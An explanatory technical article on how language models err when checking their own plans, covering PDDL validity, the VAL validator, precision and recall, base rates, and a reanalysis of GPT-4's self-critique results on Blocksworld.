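# How Language Models Err in Checking Their Own Plans: False Positives, False Negatives, Precision and Recall

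## What it means for a plan to be valid, and for a model to check its own

In self-verification, a language model judges an answer that it wrote. If the answer is a plan, meaning a list of actions meant to achieve a goal, the model can err in two ways, by accepting a plan that fails or rejecting one that works. Much of the careful evidence on these errors comes from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence. Planning researchers have an exact definition of a correct plan and programs that test for it, so they can determine whether a model's verdict was right.

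### Plans, preconditions and effects

In classical planning problems, the simplest kind that planning researchers study, nothing happens by chance and nothing changes unless the planner acts. Each problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The initial state lists the facts true at the start, and the goal is a condition on the final state. Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

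The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. As Fox and Long (2011) describe in *PDDL2.1*, a domain description contains the actions, and a separate problem description contains the particular objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain can serve any number of problems. The initial state has to list every basic fact that is true, because any fact it omits counts as false.

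A standard test domain is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks about on a table. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty |
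| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty |

Validity now has a short definition. Write s₀ for the initial state and a₁, …, aₙ for the actions of the plan in order. Each action turns one state into the next by the rule

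sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ),

which strikes out the facts that the action makes false and then adds the facts that it makes true. The plan is valid if the preconditions of every aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁ and the goal holds in sₙ. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, needed only 50 lines to state what a valid plan is in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Length and elegance play no part in the definition. A plan that wastes half its steps is valid if every step is possible and the goal holds at the end.

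### A plan that works and a plan that fails

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) includes a small Blocksworld problem and a model's attempts to solve it. Four blocks form a tower, with b4 on the table, b1 on b4, b2 on b1, and b5 on top. A fifth block, b3, is alone on the table. The goal is to have b2 on b5, b3 on b2, and b1 on b4. Since b1 is already on b4, a planner only needs to rearrange the other three blocks.

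Six steps are enough:

1. Unstack b5 from b2. Block b5 is on top of the tower and the hand is empty, so the action is possible. It leaves b2 clear.
2. Put b5 down on the table.
3. Unstack b2 from b1, which is possible because step 1 uncovered b2.
4. Stack b2 on b5. The hand holds b2 and nothing has covered b5 since step 2.
5. Pick up b3, which has stood clear on the table all along.
6. Stack b3 on b2.

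At the end, one tower is b5, b2, b3 from bottom to top, and the other is b4, b1. All three parts of the goal hold, so the plan is valid.

The model's first attempt was twice as long. It begins with the same three steps, but step 4 puts b2 on the table instead of on b5. Steps 5 and 6 pick up b3 and stack it on b2, and steps 7 and 8 pick up b5 and stack it on b3. Step 9 is to pick up b2. That block is on the table and the hand is empty, but b3 is on top of it, so one of the three preconditions fails and the plan is invalid. The remaining steps would have stacked b2 on b5, picked up b1 and stacked it on b4. Step 11 would also fail, because "pick up" works only on a block on the table, and b1 is still on b4.

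A reader can find the fault in this plan only by keeping track of where every block is after eight moves. Checking the goals against the list of actions would not reveal it, because the plan contains a stacking action for each of the three facts in the goal: b3 on b2 at step 6, b2 on b5 at step 10, and b1 on b4 at step 12.

### VAL, and why its verdict can serve as ground truth

Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, a plan validator that simulates a plan while keeping track of the current state. VAL tests each action's preconditions against that state, then applies the action's effects to get the next state. After the last action, it tests the goal. If a precondition fails, VAL can also give advice about which condition would have to change. For the twelve-step plan, the advice would be to make "b2 is clear" true before step 9. VAL does not work out which action would achieve this, a problem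 that in the worst case is as hard as planning from scratch.

VAL was developed because entrants to the third International Planning Competition, in 2002, generated more than 5,000 plans, too many to judge by hand (Howey and Long, 2003, *Validating plans with continuous effects*). Planner developers also used it to debug their own software and to settle what the formal definition of PDDL meant in doubtful cases. It is now common in research on language models. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) uses it to decide whether a plan is correct, and *SCOPE* (2026) wraps a validator of the same type, whose error trace gives the failing action, the violated conditions and any goals still unmet.

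VAL's answer depends only on the problem description and the plan, so experimenters can give the same plan to VAL and a language model and score the model's answer against VAL's. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 100 Blocksworld problems.

VAL itself can make mistakes. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it could confuse two different facts if their names ran together into the same letters. For example, a fact about objects "OA" and "OB" could be mistaken for one about "O" and "AOB". They used this flaw to build examples in which VAL accepts an incorrect plan. VAL also sometimes rejects a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions. It crashed on 111 instances from past competitions, but neither kind of wrong verdict turned up on the competition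 problems. These errors should not affect the blocks example either, because every action there has preconditions and names like b1 and b2 cannot run together ambiguously, so treating VAL's verdicts as correct looks safe for Blocksworld.

### Three jobs and two loops

A language model can propose a plan, give a verdict on one, or write a critique explaining what is wrong with it. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) calls these roles answer guesser, binary verifier and critique generator. The model that proposes plans is the generator (some papers say "solver"), and the program or language model that accepts or rejects them is the verifier; VAL is one such program. In self-verification, one model fills both roles, usually under separate prompts. For instance, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4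 the rules of the domain, the problem and the finished plan, without any reasoning that had led to the plan, and asked for a verdict with feedback.

Bohnet and colleagues use a more detailed prompt. They ask the model to copy out each action's preconditions, check them, and write down the resulting state, then end with one of three phrases: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. VAL follows the same procedure but computes each state by a fixed rule, while the model writes each state in prose and can get it wrong.

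The check of the twelve-step plan shows why a verdict and a critique need separate scores. The model correctly rejected the plan at step 9 because b2 is not clear. But it also marked "b2 is on the table" as false because b3 is on b2. This is wrong, since step 4 put b2 on the table and it stays there with b3 on top. A study that scored only verdicts would count this check as a success and miss the error that grading the critique would catch. A generator that relied on the critique would be working from an incorrect description of the table.

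Verdicts usually feed a loop, and there are two main kinds. In a resampling loop, the generator gets the same prompt every time and produces a new plan, until the verifier accepts one or the attempts run out. The loop discards rejected plans without showing them to the generator, so any variety comes from the model picking its words with some randomness. A critique would have no use here because the loop uses only the verdict.

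In a repair loop, the rejected plan goes back to the generator with the verifier's feedback. The feedback may be a bare statement that the plan is wrong, a description of the first error, or a list of all the errors. The generator writes a revised plan, the verifier checks it, and the prompt grows with each round. Valmeekam and colleagues limited the loop to 15 rounds. Bohnet and colleagues allowed ten rounds of revision and took the last plan as the answer if the model had accepted none.

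The blocks problem went through such a loop. After the verdict on step 9, the model tried to uncover b2 by first unstacking b3, and forgot that b5 was now on top of b3. Its own check caught this. The third attempt opens with exactly the six valid steps above, and then adds two more: pick up b1, and stack it on b4. The goal already holds after step 6, yet the plan as a whole is invalid, because b1 is not on the table and step 7 is therefore impossible. The model rejected that plan too, and for the right reason. The check that closes the trace accepts an eight-step version that unstacks b1 from b4 and puts it straight back, which is pointless but valid. (The appendix prints the original twelve-step plan above this last check, apparently by mistake.)

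In either loop, the search ends when the verifier accepts a plan, but continues after a rejection if any attempts remain. The two mistakes a verifier can make therefore have different consequences.

### Sound and complete verifiers, and tasks that lack them

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan, and complete if it never rejects a valid one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A useful verifier needs both, but the literature is a little loose with the terms. Stechly and colleagues call VAL a "sound verifier" but also rely on it to accept every correct answer, which is completeness. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved both properties for the checking core of their own validator, showing that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Their proof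 does not cover the part of the program that reads the input files.

Such guarantees are relative to a written description of the problem. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013), which deals with emergency response, points out that a PDDL description may give the wrong number of responders or leave out constraints that people take for granted. Even a correct validator will then approve a plan that cannot work in practice.

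For most tasks, nobody has written such a description. When someone books a trip, a program can add up the prices and compare the total with a budget. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, turned constraints of this type into automatic critics for a travel-planning benchmark, along with vaguer ones such as a variety of attractions. But no program can check a preference that the traveller never stated, and *Position* notes that real problems are often incompletely specified, with people expected to fill the gaps using common sense. Code changes are similarly hard to check. Unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs, are useful verifiers, but a faulty change can pass if no test exercises the fault, and a good change can fail if a test requires some incidental detail of the old behaviour. A test suite is therefore generally neither sound nor complete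 as a check on what the programmer wanted.

Howey and colleagues found the same limit in planning for space missions. The human planners had goals that were "technical, political, ambiguous, prioritized, secretive or changeable" and that no planning language could express. VAL could still check whether a plan was executable, but the planners had to judge for themselves whether the result was what they wanted.

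Researchers disagree about what to do in these cases. Kambhampati and colleagues would combine partial critics, each checking what it can, and would not let language models judge correctness. They compare this to NASA mission planning, where each reviewer can at best certify that they have no objection. Bohnet and colleagues observe that few planning tasks of interest have a perfect checker available when the model is used, so they try to make the model's own verdict good enough to rely on.

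## The four possible verdicts and the measures built on them

A plan is either valid or invalid, and a verifier either accepts it or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Plan is valid | Plan is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Verifier rejects | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

"Positive" means "accepted as valid", and "true" means the verdict was right. The model's rejection of the twelve-step blocks plan, for example, was a true negative.

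The standard measures all come from counts of these four outcomes. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 plans, of which VAL finds 400 valid and 600 invalid. A language model then judges the same plans. It accepts 380 of the valid ones and 180 of the invalid ones, and rejects the rest.

| Measure | Formula | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, t | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the valid plans does the verifier accept? | 380/400 = 95% |
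| False-positive rate, f | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of the invalid plans does it accept? | 180/600 = 30% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − t | What share of the valid plans does it reject? | 20/400 = 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the accepted plans are valid? | 380/560 = 68% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all plans | What share of the verdicts are right? | 800/1,000 = 80% |
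| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | How high are recall and precision together, as a harmonic mean? | 760/960 = 79% |
| Discrimination (Youden's J) | t − f | How much more often does the verifier accept a valid plan than an invalid one? | 65 points |
| Verifier gain | precision − base rate | How much more often is an accepted plan valid than an unchecked one? | 68 − 40 = 28 points |

Some papers call recall the true-positive rate or sensitivity. They also report 1 − f, the share of invalid plans that the verifier rejects, as the true-negative rate or specificity.

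A false-positive rate of 30% is realistic for a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty verifiers in mathematics and code, cites a verifier that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on competition mathematics problems.

### Precision depends on the base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate each describe one class of plan, the valid or the invalid. Precision mixes the two classes, so it also depends on how many of each the verifier receives. Let p be the base rate, the share of submitted plans that are valid. The verifier accepts a share t of the valid plans, which is pt of all plans. It also accepts a share f of the invalid ones, or (1 − p)f of all plans. The total, pt + (1 − p)f, is the chance that it accepts the next plan, and the same expression appears in the analysis of resampling by Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time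 Verification via Optimal Transport*. Dividing the valid acceptances by all acceptances gives

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With 1,000 plans, t = 95% and f = 30%, the formula gives very different results at different base rates:

| Base rate | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 93% | 13 points |
| 40% | 380 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 68% | 28 points |
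| 10% | 95 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 26% | 16 points |

The verifier is the same in every row. It looks reliable on easy tasks because the generator produces few invalid plans for it to accept by mistake. On hard tasks, nearly three-quarters of the plans it accepts are invalid.

Base rates vary this much in practice. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains and checked the plans with VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in the Spanner domain but only 15 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 10 problems in Floortile, and only 3 when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string. If the models gave one invalid plan for each problem they failed to solve, the verifier in the example would have a precision of 100%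 on Gemini's Spanner plans, because there would be no invalid plans to accept, and 61% on its Sokoban plans. The verifier's precision would be just under 50% on GPT-5's Floortile plans and 18% on the versions with random names.

A precision measured on one test set therefore does not carry over to another, even if researchers balanced the set on purpose. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave their verifiers four correct and four incorrect answers per problem where they could. This is a good way to measure t and f, but any precision calculated from such a sample applies only to a base rate of about 50%.

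Writing the formula in terms of odds shows what a verifier needs on hard tasks:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × t / f.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by t/f, the recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is about 3.2 in the example. At a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9. Reaching 90% precision requires odds of 9 to 1, which are 81 times higher, so a verifier with 95% recall can accept at most about 1.2% of invalid plans. Halving the false-positive rate doubles t/f, while raising recall from 95% to 100% increases it by only about 5%.

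All this treats t and f as fixed properties of the verifier, which is only roughly true. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on mathematics, knowledge and language-reasoning problems. Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers when the problems were easier, and caught fewer of the incorrect ones when the generator was stronger. A better generator therefore raises the base rate but may also raise f. If p rose from 40% to 60% while f rose from 30% to 45%, precision would be 76%, compared with 83% if f had stayed at 30%. Prompt wording also affects verdicts. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) used language models to detect fabricated academic citations, and found that rewording the prompt could change a model's rate of wrongly flagging genuine citations by 10 to 37 percentage points. For a new task, the best estimate of precision comes from putting t, f and the new base rate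 into the formula, ideally after measuring t and f again on a small sample.

### The verifier that accepts everything

A program that prints "valid" for every plan has a recall of 100% because it never produces a false negative. Its false-positive rate is also 100%, so its precision is p / (p + 1 − p) = p, where p is the base rate. Its discrimination and verifier gain are both zero. A coin toss does no better, since accepting half of the valid plans and half of the invalid ones also gives a precision equal to the base rate.

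Any claim of high recall should therefore include a comparison with a verifier that accepts every plan. In the self-critique experiments of Bohnet and colleagues on Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, recall was high, precision was lower and false negatives were very rare. A model that accepted everything could also fit that description. But such a model would have ended every loop at the first plan, and only about 56% of first plans were valid. With the model's own verdicts, the loop reached about 80%, so those verdicts must have carried some information about which plans were valid.

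Substituting the formula for precision into the definition of verifier gain gives

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The gain is positive exactly when the verifier accepts a larger share of valid plans than of invalid ones. It is zero when the base rate is 0% or 100%, because the plans are then all invalid or all valid. This is why the gain in the table above is largest in the middle row, even though precision is highest in the top row.

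Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced verifier gain because a verifier's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it helps. Verifier gain is the verifier's precision minus the generator's unaided accuracy. They treat precision as the limiting accuracy of a resampling loop. The generator's unaided accuracy equals the base rate when every plan goes to the verifier.

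Their measure can overstate the benefit of filtering if it pools plans from problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose a generator writes 100 plans for each of two problems, and its plans are always valid for the easy one and never valid for the hard one. A verifier that accepts 90 plans for the easy problem and 10 for the hard one has a pooled precision of 90%, which is 40 points above the base rate of 50%. Yet filtering helps with neither problem, because all the plans for the easy one are valid and all the plans for the hard one are invalid. Lu and colleagues assume that the generator has some chance of finding a correct solution, which rules out this extreme case but not milder ones. Zhou and colleagues avoid the overstatement by calculating precision separately for each problem and then averaging. Their measure, which they call verification gain, is zero in this example.

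### Accuracy when the classes are unequal

Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other, because a verifier can score well by always choosing the larger class. In an example from outside planning, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback that models had written on students' faulty programs. Human experts had found only about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The first judge's precision would be 94%, only 1.5 points higher than the second's.

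Accuracy can even rank judges in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Because the set contains so little invalid feedback, Gemini's accuracy is about 82%, compared with 91% for the more lenient judge. Yet Gemini's discrimination is 37 points, compared with 21 for the lenient judge.

F1 has a related weakness because its formula omits true negatives. At a base rate of 80%, a program that accepts everything has an F1 of 89%, close to the 94% of the verifier with 95% recall and a 30% false-positive rate.

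*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends Youden's J instead, or balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and always gives the same ranking. In its example, two judges checked 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, and the higher F1. But a program that flagged nothing would be 92% accurate, better than either judge. J is 61 points for A, 49 for B and zero for the program.

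Collot and colleagues base their argument on comparing models by the share of their outputs that a judge accepts. If the true share of valid plans is x, the judge will accept a share of tx + f(1 − x). The measured difference between two generators is therefore the true difference multiplied by t − f, which is J. If two generators produce valid plans 60% and 40% of the time, the verifier in the example would accept 69% and 56% of their plans, reducing the gap from 20 points to 13. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

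Someone who wants a plan that works, rather than a ranking of generators, may prefer a verifier with a lower J. *Checking the Checkers* cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J is about 59 points, compared with 65 for the example verifier. But at a base rate of 10%, its precision would be 77%, compared with 26% for the example verifier, if its error rates stayed the same. They might not, because the incorrect answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. Rejecting so many correct answers may be acceptable if the generator can easily produce more.

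### When a detected fault is the positive

Many papers on error detection use "positive" for a detected fault, which reverses the meaning of most of these terms. Kim and colleagues count a fabricated citation as a positive. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) count an erroneous action in a household robot's plan as a positive, so their recall is the share of bad steps that a judge catches. High recall here means that the verifier lets few faults through, whereas it means that the verifier rejects few good plans when acceptance is the positive.

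| Term when a fault is the positive | What it refers to | Equivalent when acceptance is the positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | a valid plan that the verifier rejects | false negative |
| False negative | an invalid plan that the verifier accepts | false positive |
| Recall | share of invalid plans rejected | 1 − f |
| False-positive rate | share of valid plans rejected | 1 − t |
| Precision | share of rejected plans that are invalid | TN / (TN + FN), the negative predictive value |
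| Base rate | share of plans that are invalid | 1 − p |
| Accuracy and J | unchanged | unchanged |

The verifier in the original example, with 400 valid plans out of 1,000, has a recall of 95% and a precision of 68% when accepting a plan counts as the positive. When finding a fault counts as the positive, the same 1,000 verdicts give a recall of 70% and a precision of 95%. A reader who missed the change of convention could think these figures described two verifiers with opposite weaknesses.

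In the citation study, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the fabricated citations but also flagged 70% of the genuine ones. With acceptance as the positive, its recall is only 30%. Its main problem is that it rejects too much, although the 91% could be mistaken for the high recall of a lenient verifier.

A verifier that flags everything is the opposite of the accept-everything baseline. Kim and colleagues found that some small models came close, flagging more than 95% of the entries. These models missed few fabrications, but at realistic rates of fabrication their flags were hardly more likely to be right than a random pick. The precision of better models also depends on the base rate. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of fabricated citations and wrongly flagged 15.4% of genuine ones. If 30% of citations were fabricated, 72% of its flags would be right, but at 2%, a more realistic figure for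 conference papers, only 11% would be.

Recall and false-positive rates convert by subtraction from 1, but precision does not convert without the base rate. If a paper gives only the recall r and precision q for faults, the share of valid plans that the verifier wrongly rejects is

1 − t = r(1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq).

In the example, r = 70%, q = 95.5% and p = 40% again give the false-negative rate of 5%. A reader cannot calculate t unless the paper also reports how many of the plans were faulty.

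### Verdicts of "unknown"

A verifier may also give no usable verdict, because the model declines to commit, runs out of space or writes something the experimenters' program cannot read. The figures then depend on how the experimenters count these cases. Suppose a verifier checks 400 valid and 600 invalid plans and gives no usable verdict on a fifth of each. It accepts 300 of the valid plans and rejects 20, and it accepts 120 of the invalid plans and rejects 360.

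| How "unknown" counts | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94% | 25% | 71% | 83% |
| As an acceptance | 95% | 40% | 61% | 74% |
| As a rejection | 75% | 20% | 71% | 78% |
| Half as each | 85% | 30% | 65% | 76% |

Recall ranges from 75% to 95% with no change in the verifier's output. Precision is the same whether the unknowns are left out or counted as rejections, because it depends only on the accepted plans.

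Published studies differ in how they count cases without a clear verdict. Zhou and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as half an acceptance and half a rejection, while Lu and colleagues discard outputs that lack a final answer in the required format. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out unknowns, which made up 6.9% of the results for GPT-5 and 34.6% for the older GPT-4o. Leaving cases out is risky if they are the difficult ones, because a verifier that answered only when the plan was obviously right or wrong could score close to 100%.

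Kim and colleagues guard against this by reporting how often each verifier reaches a verdict and by scoring the undecided cases in several ways. Their own rule-based citation checker left 14% of entries undecided. It caught 82% of the fabricated citations when undecided entries counted as genuine, and 99% when they counted as fabricated. Counting them as fabricated also raised the share of genuine citations wrongly flagged from 5% to 14%.

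The best way to count an "unknown" verdict depends on what happens to the undecided plan in practice. A resampling loop treats "unknown" as a rejection, so an experiment meant to predict that loop's performance should do the same.

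## False positives: accepting a plan that fails

The best-known figure for false positives in planning comes from a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4 accepted 84% of the invalid plans. That figure describes plans that came out of a loop. GPT-4 accepted a much smaller share of the invalid plans when it checked single plans.

### GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems

Valmeekam and colleagues generated 100 random Blocksworld problems and had GPT-4 both write and check the plans. The generator's prompt described the domain in English and gave one solved example, while the verifier's prompt had no example. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds in a repair loop to produce a plan that it accepted. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero. For comparison, they had GPT-4 answer once with no check, and ran the loop with VAL as the verifier.

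| Method | Problems solved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no check | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Loop with GPT-4 as verifier | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| Loop with VAL as verifier | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |

The generator solved 15 more problems with self-checking than with no checking, and 48 more with VAL. Both loops used the same generator, so the gap of 33 problems must come from the verdicts and the feedback. To separate the two, the experimenters varied the feedback in the VAL loop, using 50 problems for each version. When told only that its plan was invalid, the generator solved 74% of the problems. When told the first error, or every error, it solved 86%. That difference of six problems could be chance, but correct verdicts alone clearly brought most of the improvement over the 40% solved without checking.

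To score GPT-4 as a verifier, the experimenters took the last plan of each run and compared GPT-4's verdict with VAL's:

| | Final plan is valid | Final plan is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepted | 54 | 38 |
| GPT-4 rejected | 1 | 7 |

GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 correct final plans, a recall of 98%, and 38 of the 45 incorrect ones, a false-positive rate of 84%. Its discrimination, the difference between these rates, is only 14 points. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 54 were correct, a precision of 59%. Accepting all 100 plans would have given a precision of 55%, so GPT-4's verdicts seem to have added less than 4 points.

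Later work has treated these figures as a measure of how well the verifier performs. Bohnet and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment as evidence that earlier models had high false-positive rates and "missed nearly all of the true negatives".

### Why the 84% overstates GPT-4's leniency

The table contains only GPT-4's final verdict on each problem. The runs averaged 3.48 rounds over 100 problems, which makes about 348 plans and, if GPT-4 checked each plan once, as many verdicts. Only 92 of these were acceptances, because each run stopped at its first acceptance. The other 256 or so were rejections, and the table includes only eight of them, from the runs that ended without an acceptance. The table therefore omits most of the invalid plans that GPT-4 correctly rejected.

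A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the generator draws every plan independently and that a share p of its plans are valid. The verifier has recall t and false-positive rate f, so it rejects the next plan with probability

r = 1 − pt − (1 − p)f.

A run ends on an accepted invalid plan if the verifier makes a false positive in any round it reaches. With a limit of n rounds, this has probability (1 − p)f(1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹). To end on a rejected invalid plan, the run needs n rejections in a row, the last of them of an invalid plan, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f)rⁿ⁻¹. Among runs that end on an invalid plan, the share marked "accepted" is therefore

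f(1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹) / [f(1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹) + (1 − f)rⁿ⁻¹].

The value of p is 40%, GPT-4's unaided accuracy. The table below uses 84.5% for t and 18.6% for f, the rates Stechly and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on single Blocksworld plans outside a loop. With these values, r is about 55%.

| Limit on rounds | Invalid final plans marked "accepted" | Valid final plans marked "accepted" |
|---|---|---|
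| 1 | 18.6% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 39% | 94% |
| 3 | 58% | 97% |
| 5 | 84% | 99% |
| 15 | 99.95% | 99.998% |

Every row uses the same verifier. Its discrimination is 66 points on single plans, but would be less than a tenth of a point if measured on the final plans after 15 rounds. By then, almost every run has ended with the verifier accepting a plan, good or bad.

This distortion does not affect precision, which depends only on the accepted plans. In this model, an acceptance in round 12 is as likely to be right as one in round 1, so precision is 75% in every row. The 59% precision in the real experiment is therefore a fair description of the loop's output, but the 98% recall and the 84% false-positive rate are poor measures of how GPT-4 judged a typical plan.

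The real loop's plans, unlike the model's, were not independent, because the generator saw its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, and because some problems were harder than others. A generator can also get stuck on one plan. In a trace that Stechly and colleagues published from Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the domain with misleading names, GPT-4 proposed the same eight-step plan twice in a row. Eight of the 100 runs in the 2023 experiment ended in rejection, whereas the model predicts about one in 8,000. The real loop's precision was also lower than the predicted 75%. Hard problems may explain part of this, because if the generator never finds a valid plan for a problem, any plan accepted for it is a false positive.

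The number of rounds allows a rough estimate of the false positive rate that does not assume independence. Of the 348 verdicts, 38 were false positives, 54 were true positives and at least one was a false negative. If the other 255 were all correct rejections, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. Even if it rejected 54 valid plans, as many as it accepted, the rate would be only 16%. A few hopeless runs may have supplied many of the rejections. If the eight runs that ended in rejection used all 15 rounds, they account for 120 rejections, and leaving them out raises the 13% to 22%. All these estimates are far below 84% and close to the 18.6% from single plans.

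The comparison with a verifier that accepts everything also needs correcting, because such a verifier would have stopped every run at the first plan, and only 40% of those plans were valid. Against that baseline, the gain with GPT-4 as verifier is 19 points instead of 4. GPT-4's verdicts may not account for all of this gain. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the loop gives the generator several chances to produce a plan, which could itself have helped.

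The loop is still not safe to rely on. Of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved, 38 would have failed, and a user would have had no way to tell which ones.

The same caution applies to any study that scores verdicts while a revision loop runs. Bohnet and colleagues plot their model's verdicts over ten rounds of revision and describe accumulating false positives as the most frequent error. False positives must accumulate in such a loop, because each one ends its run and stays in the final count, while a correct rejection leads to another round.

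### Which faulty plans get through

Tests on single plans avoid the problem and can also show which faults a verifier misses. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check several sets of 100 Blocksworld plans. One set contained plans with an impossible action, and another contained plans in which every action was possible but the goal did not hold at the end. A third contained random plans, and another contained plans GPT-4 had written, 45 of which were invalid. The researchers compared each verdict with VAL's and checked whether GPT-4 had named the right fault, meaning the first impossible action with its unmet preconditions, or the unmet goals.

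| Type of invalid plan | GPT-4 accepted | GPT-4 named the right fault |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, with an impossible action | 30 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Constructed, goal not reached | 2 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Random | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| GPT-4's own, with an impossible action | 15 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-4's own, goal not reached | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Of the 49 false positives, 45 involved an impossible action. (The same paper's summary table has 64 false positives instead of 49. Using 49 in the calculation above lowers f to 14%, but still leaves about 99.9% of invalid final plans marked "accepted" after 15 rounds.)

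GPT-4 accepted only 2% of the constructed plans that missed the goal, but this is weak evidence that it was comparing the final state with the goal. Of the 98 plans it rejected, it identified the type of fault in only 12. It rejected the other 86 without identifying the missed goal as the problem, and a verifier that rejects plans for imaginary faults will reject some bad ones by luck.

GPT-4 accepted 38% of its own invalid plans, a higher rate than for the constructed ones, but there may be a selection effect here too. The set of GPT-4's own plans contained 55 valid and 45 invalid ones, the same split as the final plans in the 2023 loop. If Stechly and colleagues reused those plans, GPT-4 had already accepted most of the invalid ones once, so the set would contain unusually many faults that it tends to miss.

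Impossible actions matter most in practice because models produce so many of them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluated four language models on problems that needed between 2 and 30 actions, and found that impossible actions were the most frequent failure. It recommends using validators to block them. Some of the agents in the study could inspect the current state before acting, but they committed to impossible actions without doing so.

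### Five ways a check can fail

GPT-4's false positives are hard to diagnose because one of the main prompts instructed it to answer only "Plan is valid" if it found no fault. Models that write out their checks leave more evidence of why they missed a fault. Their traces and the blocks problem from earlier suggest five causes.

**The model never checks a precondition.** Step 9 of the twelve-step blocks plan fails only one of its three preconditions, that b2 is clear, so a verifier that skipped that check would accept the step.

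Bohnet and colleagues give indirect evidence that models often skip checks. Their loop solved 79.5% of 1,000 problems when they told the model to copy out and test every precondition. This fell to 64.0% when they removed the three numbered instructions for checking an action, along with the definition of the domain. It fell to 57.5% when they asked only for the plan to be verified by step-by-step reasoning, barely above the 56.1% of first plans that were valid. The number of calls to the model also dropped, from 6,100 to 3,400, or from about three rounds per problem to 1.7. With less detailed instructions, the model accepted plans sooner, and the extra acceptances were mostly wrong.

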